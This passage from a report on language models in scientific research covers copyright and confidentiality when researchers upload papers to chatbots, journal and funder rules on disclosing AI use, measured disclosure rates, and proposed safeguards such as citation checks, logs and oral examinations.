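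Publishers have reasons to resist because they sell AI licences and, in some cases, their own AI tools. Elsevier's Scopus AI, for example, summarises papers from the company's database. Universities can have interests on both sides, as at MIT, where the libraries want broad rights for readers while the university's own publishers may want income from AI licences. A reasonable compromise would forbid tools that train on uploaded articles and allow those that delete the text after answering.

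### What researchers upload

Researchers also give tools text themselves, and three kinds of law can apply.

| Law | What it covers | What an upload may do |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The wording of a text | Make a copy without permission |
| Confidentiality | Information shared on condition of secrecy | Reveal it to an outside company |
| Patent novelty | Whether an invention is still new | Make the invention public too early |

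The ecologist normally owns the copyright in her unpublished draft, so she may upload it. To protect its ideas, she has to rely on the chatbot company's terms, which may let the company keep her text. The Copyright Office notes, for instance, that OpenAI trains on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If she promised a collaborator to keep the plan secret, she is still bound by that promise even though she owns the draft.

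An inventor who makes her invention public can still apply for a US patent within a year. In Europe, she generally has to apply before the invention becomes public, and telling even one person who has no duty of secrecy can make it public. It is unclear when telling a chatbot has the same effect. Sharing a public link to the conversation almost certainly would, while using a service with a strict confidentiality agreement probably would not. It is safer to apply before discussing the invention with a chatbot that offers no such agreement.

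### Three cases under current law

In each case, a researcher at an American university uploads a document to an outside company's chatbot and asks for a summary.

The first document is an open-access article under a CC BY licence. The researcher may upload it, and she may publish the summary if she credits the authors and follows the licence's other terms. The company may store and index the article on the same terms. If she publishes a close paraphrase without credit, she, not the company, breaks the licence. Under the current version, she regains her rights if she adds the credit within 30 days of discovering the omission. If the article is free to read but has no open licence, she must rely on fair use, as she would for a subscription article.

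The second document is an article from the university's subscription. A private summary for non-commercial research is probably fair use, because she has lawful access, the article is factual and she isn't distributing copies. A company scientist has a weaker case. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court ruled against an oil company whose researcher had photocopied whole journal articles for his files, partly because the company could have bought a licence.

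Even if her copying is fair, the library's contract may forbid the upload. The university would face the publisher's complaint and could discipline her under its own rules. If the copying isn't fair, she is directly liable for making the copy, and the chatbot company may be liable for copies it keeps or reuses.

Her position would be different in Europe. A German university could argue that its right to mine text for research overrides the contract, since the EU definition of text mining, quoted in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), includes "any automated analytical technique" for analysing text. It is less certain that this right covers copies on a chatbot company's servers. In Britain, researchers can't pass copies made under the text-mining exception to anyone else without permission, so uploading them to a chatbot could infringe copyright.

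The third document is a manuscript that a journal sent her for peer review. She should not upload it unless the journal permits this. The authors usually still own the copyright, and US courts are less willing to find fair use when a work is unpublished. Even if the copying is fair use, her duty of confidentiality rules out uploading it without permission, because the journal gave her the manuscript only to review. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI tools that can't guarantee confidentiality.

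The reviewer would be responsible for the breach. The journal could stop using her as a reviewer, her university could investigate, and the authors might sue if they lost something valuable, such as a patent. Europe's patent law exception for disclosures that abuse an inventor's trust lasts only six months and may not cover a careless upload. A model that runs entirely on her own computer would keep the manuscript from outside companies, but she would still need to check whether the journal allows it.

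## Which rules and safeguards have been proposed, and do they address the harms?

In most of their rules, journals and funders ask researchers to disclose when they used a language model and to take responsibility for the result. Few journal authors disclose their use, though disclosure is far more common at conferences that ask for a statement. Even a complete statement can't show that an author understands the hypothesis. Questioning researchers when they can't use a model would be a better check, but nobody has tested how well it works. None of the main rules is meant to stop researchers from all pursuing the same ideas.

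### What should stay human?

People who write these rules have to decide what kind of helper a language model is. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) brought together four groups of scientists who disagree about this, and each group replied to the others.

Eric Schulz's group sees no need for new rules because it thinks of a model as a knowledgeable research assistant who sometimes makes mistakes. Human assistants also make errors, plagiarise and invent data, so science already requires researchers to check what they receive, cite their sources and take responsibility for the paper.

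The other three groups reject the comparison. Marco Marelli's group points out that a supervisor can ask an assistant for reasons, correct a mistake and expect the assistant to learn from it. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman add that only people can be accountable, so a scientist who treats a model as a real colleague is treating it as a person. These are good objections to the label, but they don't undermine the advice to check everything. The comparison also fails in practice because a supervisor learns over the years where a student tends to go wrong, whereas a company can change its model overnight. Schulz's group once couldn't reproduce its own results while revising a paper, probably because the model had changed, and it recommends open models that researchers can run themselves.

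Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West think scientists overuse language models. They object most strongly to using them for literature reviews, because a model writes a claim and then predicts a citation for it, while a scholar starts from the paper. They prefer small, specialised programs that people can test on a single task. Schulz's group replies that one general tool saves scientists from building and learning dozens of others. Marelli's group replies that specialised tools make mistakes too, and that a ban would lead scientists to use models in secret.

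Bender's group doubted that language models would outperform other tools at searching and summarising papers. OpenScholar's results have since contradicted this, and the objection about citations applies mainly to models that answer without retrieving papers first. Bender's group doesn't ask for a ban, and thinks existing norms already forbid the worst uses. For example, it says that having a model write a first draft breaks the rules on plagiarism because nobody can tell where the text came from.

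Marelli's group prefers principles to strict regulation, and puts transparency first. It proposes that authors say which model they used and how, and publish their prompts and the model's answers where they can. It argues that readers deserve a warning because no author can fully verify the sources of model-written text. The same problem applies at least as strongly to model-generated ideas. Bender's group warned that scientists with a deadline will be tempted to skip the checking, and noted that no published study had measured how much effort it takes or how accurately researchers do it.

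Botvinick and Gershman argue that however capable models become, people should choose which problems to study, and human understanding should remain the goal of basic science. They argue that the choice of problems depends on values, which change. Scientists once studied homosexuality as a disorder, and a model that reflected the views of that time might have kept proposing such studies. Schulz's group asks why scientists should refuse help from a system that has a record of picking fruitful topics. But someone has to decide what counts as fruitful, so this reply doesn't remove the need for human judgement. The ecologist can let a model list 200 explanations for early birdsong and still decide whether city blackbirds deserve the money more than farmland birds.

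All four groups hold researchers responsible for what they publish. Schulz's and Bender's groups want no new rules, for nearly opposite reasons. Journals have mostly sided with Marelli's group.

### What journals ask for

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. *Use of AI by Authors* says journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work, and to explain how in the cover letter and the paper. Authors can't list a chatbot as an author or cite its output as a primary source, and failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also makes people responsible for citing the right sources and ruling out plagiarism, because AI tools may use other people's work without attribution.

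The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) also rules out AI authors and asks authors to state in the methods section which AI tool they used and how. Its later retraction guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement among the grounds for retracting a paper, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

Publishers agree that a model can't be an author but differ on disclosure. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration, while Springer Nature exempts copy-editing. John Benjamins' *AI policy* allows some uses without disclosure and forbids others even if they are disclosed. The medical journal JAMA is stricter, barring AI-generated references and saying authors should not use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). In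 September 2025 the publishers' association STM proposed a shared classification of AI uses, and Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* reports that a consultation on a global standard has followed.

These rules cover writing more clearly than hypotheses. Suppose the ecologist gets the rush-hour idea from a model, then does the fieldwork and writing herself. COPE's statement covers AI used to write, produce images, and collect or analyse data, so read literally, it doesn't require her to mention the model. ICMJE's rule covers AI used "in the production of submitted work", which could include the hypothesis, but an author might reasonably take it to mean only the manuscript.

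Computer scientists do want such uses disclosed. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 of them how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). Proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54, the third-highest rating, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Finding research topics or gaps scored lower than proposing hypotheses. This distinction is awkward because a model asked what is missing from the literature on dawn song can reply with a hypothesis.

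Disclosing the use of a language model takes an honest author a few minutes and may lose them some goodwill. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a doctoral student. The participants were members of the public, and nobody told them whether the researcher had checked the output. Even so, an author who expects editors to react the same way has a reason not to disclose.

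### How many authors disclose?

Disclosure rates vary enormously. The table gives the main measurements.

| Study | Papers | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers in many fields, published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles published in 2025 | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference | 40% |
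| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference | 64% |

Much of the variation in disclosure rates depends on how and where journals and conferences ask about AI use. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI, and its 64% figure includes authors who wrote that they had used none. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found disclosure statements in 7.0% of Elsevier's engineering articles in 2025, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none in the sampled articles from the American Chemical Society. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with disclosures. A box on a form seems to prompt more disclosure than a sentence in the instructions to authors, although Cokyasar didn't test this directly.

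*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compared journals with and without AI policies. About 70% of the 5,114 journals had one, and AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in both groups. Nearly all of these policies allow AI and only ask authors to declare it, so the growth doesn't show that they failed, but the lack of declarations does. He and Bu found 76 declarations in their full-text sample, and estimate that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 were in journals with a policy, close to the share of all journals that had one, so having a policy doesn't seem to have made much difference to disclosure. However, the sample contained few subscription articles and probably missed many of Elsevier's declarations.

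The BMJ figure is more informative because the publisher had made disclosure compulsory in April 2024, according to the conference abstract *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues). Earlier studies had put AI use at 28% to 76%, according to a summary of *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026). If those rates applied to these manuscripts, only between one in thirteen and one in five AI users disclosed their use. The true gap is probably smaller, because scientists who use AI in their research may not have used it for the paper they submitted.

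Editors can check whether a paper includes a disclosure statement but not whether the statement is true, and AI-writing detectors help little. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) applied a detector to economics working papers. Only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use, and only about one in seven disclosing papers was flagged. Most economists who disclosed had used AI on their data or code. Neither that use nor taking a hypothesis from a language model leaves a trace in the prose.

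Even when disclosure rates are high, the statements can be empty. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions. It said that a model had only polished the language and had played no part in the ideas. A detector classed the statement as AI-written. Across all the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing, which the surveyed researchers thought rarely needs disclosing. Only 23% said that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work.

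Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest a template that would require authors to say whether they used AI to propose hypotheses and how they checked the result, for example by searching the literature for signs of plagiarism. This would help the ornithologist with the robin study, because the ecologist would have to do a search or lie about it. More detailed forms such as CRediT-AIR would help too. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), asks journals to monitor compliance and report on it regularly. Journals that did this could at least find out which questions authors answer honestly.

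### Funders and governments

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has gone further than journals. For applications due from September 25, 2025, it won't consider proposals substantially developed by AI, which it does not regard as applicants' original ideas. Applicants may still use AI for limited help. NIH also limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, a rule it introduced after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

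NIH can enforce the limit by counting, but the ban on AI-developed proposals is much harder to enforce. NIH plans to use detection software, and it can withhold future awards or end a grant if it discovers a violation after making the award. But the software can't detect a model's hypothesis if an ecologist rewrites it in her own words. It is more likely to flag someone who thought of the idea herself and had a model polish the text.

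The limit could improve applications in a way NIH may not have intended. In Duede and colleagues' model, faster writing leads researchers to put out more half-finished projects. Someone with only six chances a year has a reason to develop each idea further. The limit disadvantages the few investigators with more than six good ideas, and their junior colleagues if the grants would have paid for posts. It reduces the number of proposals by design, but nobody has shown that it improves them, and it doesn't apply to papers.

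The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024 and revised in April 2025, are not binding. The Commission asks researchers to say which tools they used "substantially". It suggests that developing hypotheses and identifying research gaps can count as substantial use while basic help with writing doesn't, which is clearer than the journal rules on this point. It also advises researchers to avoid AI in sensitive work such as peer review, and asks universities to provide training and, if possible, tools that they run or control themselves.

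This advice covers most of the concerns about secrecy, credit and errors. Locally run tools cost money, but they protect unpublished plans and give researchers without a grant access to a decent model. However, the Commission doesn't check whether anyone follows the guidelines, and journals' experience with compulsory disclosure suggests that many researchers won't.

### Can a disclosure show that the author understands?

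Suppose two ecologists publish the Sunday test, and both honestly disclose that a model proposed the hypothesis. One can explain why an unchanged Sunday chorus wouldn't rule out traffic noise, while the other has never thought about it. Readers couldn't learn this from the disclosures, which are identical.

Mirończuk points out that a disclosure records that someone used a model but can't show that the author has "authorial warrant", his term for the ability to understand, justify and defend a particular claim. He separates routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, where a model's output becomes the basis for a decision about the research. The same task can be either. For example, an ecologist who asks a model for a list of papers has delegated a routine job if she assesses each paper and also searches elsewhere. The delegation becomes cognitive if she treats the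 list as the whole literature and picks her research question from it.

Mirończuk therefore proposes questions for researchers to ask themselves while they work. If a model helped choose a method, can they explain why the method suits the question? If the model helped frame the problem, is the research question still their own? He suggests that any declaration about responsibility should confirm that the author followed good practice, not just list tools. He admits that a dishonest author could sign such a declaration as easily as a disclosure of tools.

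Disclosure is still worth keeping, though the argument is right about its limits. Reviewers who know that a hypothesis came from a model know where to start asking questions. A record of which model someone used also matters for repeating the work, as Mirończuk accepts. *The Epistemic Downside of Using LLM-Based Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025) calls for more elaborate disclosures, but notes that Hosseini and colleagues, who had helped to draft earlier guidelines, now think disclosure should be voluntary. Voluntary disclosure would remove the pressure to file empty statements, but researchers with the most to hide would be the first to stop disclosing.

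### Training and exams without AI

Universities are better placed than journals to find out what researchers understand, because they can question them directly. Mirończuk proposes questioning researchers live, without a model to help them, about the evidence, assumptions, methods and limits of their work. An examiner could ask a doctoral student why he compared Sundays with weekdays, what else changes on a Sunday, and which result would make him give up the idea.

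This targets overreliance and the illusion of understanding. It is less effective at detecting never-skilling, since a student can learn to defend a hypothesis they could not have thought of. To test for that, the examiner could describe an unfamiliar observation, such as robins singing at midnight, and ask for two explanations and a way to tell them apart. The student would have no access to AI during the exam, so nobody would need to detect its use.

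Oral examinations mainly require staff time. If two examiners each spend half an hour on a student, a department with 60 doctoral students needs 60 staff hours a year, which is manageable. The examinations can also be unfair. Some students think well but speak badly under pressure, especially in a second language, so a single conversation can give examiners the wrong impression. Mirończuk says that nobody has tested whether these methods work, are practical or treat students fairly across disciplines.

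Training is cheaper to introduce, and many researchers feel they have had too little. Students probably gain more from comparing a model's proposals, rejecting some and explaining why than from a lecture on invented references, which software can already catch. Such training could also include think-first methods, which at least one experiment supports. A university can easily record attendance, but that doesn't show whether anyone works differently afterwards.

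### What toolmakers could build

A citation check is the easiest safeguard to build. A program can look up each reference in a database before the researcher sees it, and journals could run the same check at little cost before accepting a paper. A simple version worked well on web addresses in Rao and colleagues' tests, so this is one of the few safeguards with direct evidence. Journals would have to investigate a failed match before concluding that the reference is fake, because genuine papers in small or regional journals are the most likely to be missing from the database.

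JAMA's ban on AI-generated references is meant to prevent the same harm but is harder to enforce. An editor who finds an invented reference can suspect that a model produced it, but nobody can tell whether a correct reference came from a person or a model.

Tracing ideas to their sources is harder than checking references. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (Jiomekong, McGinty and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge graphs, databases that store links between papers, methods, data and findings. The Open Research Knowledge Graph, for instance, lets researchers describe and compare the contributions of papers in their field. If someone had entered the robin study as a comparison of birdsong on weekdays and Sundays, a tool could find the study by its design, whatever name the ornithologist had given the method. But researchers publish about 3 million papers a year, and people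 still have to check the entries that software extracts. Little-known studies are the most likely to be missing. Jiomekong and colleagues also offer no evidence that such graphs lead to fairer credit.

Toolmakers could also log each hypothesis their systems suggest, along with the date, the exact model version, the researcher's prompt, the passages the tool retrieved, the full answer and what the researcher kept. If the robin study were among the retrieved passages, the log would show that the ecologist's tool had retrieved it without crediting it. If it weren't, the idea could still have come from the model's training, which the log couldn't show. Logs are therefore more useful for search tools than for models that answer from training alone.

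A log is better evidence than a disclosure because the software records it at the time, although a researcher could still use a different chatbot for anything they didn't want logged. A season's log might run to hundreds of pages and include a collaborator's unpublished plans, so few people could publish theirs in full. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by keeping their logs private and showing them to an investigator if a dispute arises. There is no evidence yet that logs deter misuse.

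Mirończuk also asks toolmakers to build in "productive friction", where the software prompts researchers to name a source, state an uncertainty or list the alternatives they rejected. This targets overreliance more directly than any of the records do. The Harvard experiments that Requarth describes suggest that such designs can work but that users dislike them, so companies may not adopt them unless universities demand it.

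### Harms with and without a remedy

The table matches the harms to the proposals. Three harms have no rule or safeguard aimed at them, and homogenisation has only research prototypes.

| Harm | Proposals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references | Citation checks; JAMA's ban | Miss false claims about real papers |
| Accepting weak hypotheses | Live questioning; productive friction | Little or no testing on researchers |
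| Time spent checking | Automatic citation checks | Disclosures and logs add work |
| Deskilling and never-skilling | Training; exams without AI; think-first methods | Little evidence on researchers |
| Homogenisation | Varied personas; systems that give people different ideas | No rule requires them |
| Half-finished papers | None | NIH's limit covers only grant applications |
| Borrowed ideas without credit | Duty to cite sources; search statements; knowledge graphs; logs | Can't trace ideas from a model's training |
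| Credit for a model's ideas | Disclosure; bans on AI authors; CRediT-AIR; the Leiden Declaration | Few authors disclose, and editors can't verify it |
| Preference for famous work | None | Knowledge graphs might help indirectly |
| Unequal access to models | Open models; tools run by universities | The strongest models remain private |
| Fewer junior posts | None | Training doesn't create posts |
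| Training on papers without permission | Licensing; opt-outs | Authors receive little |
| Leaks of unpublished work | Bans on uploading; locally run models | Journals can't see most uploads |
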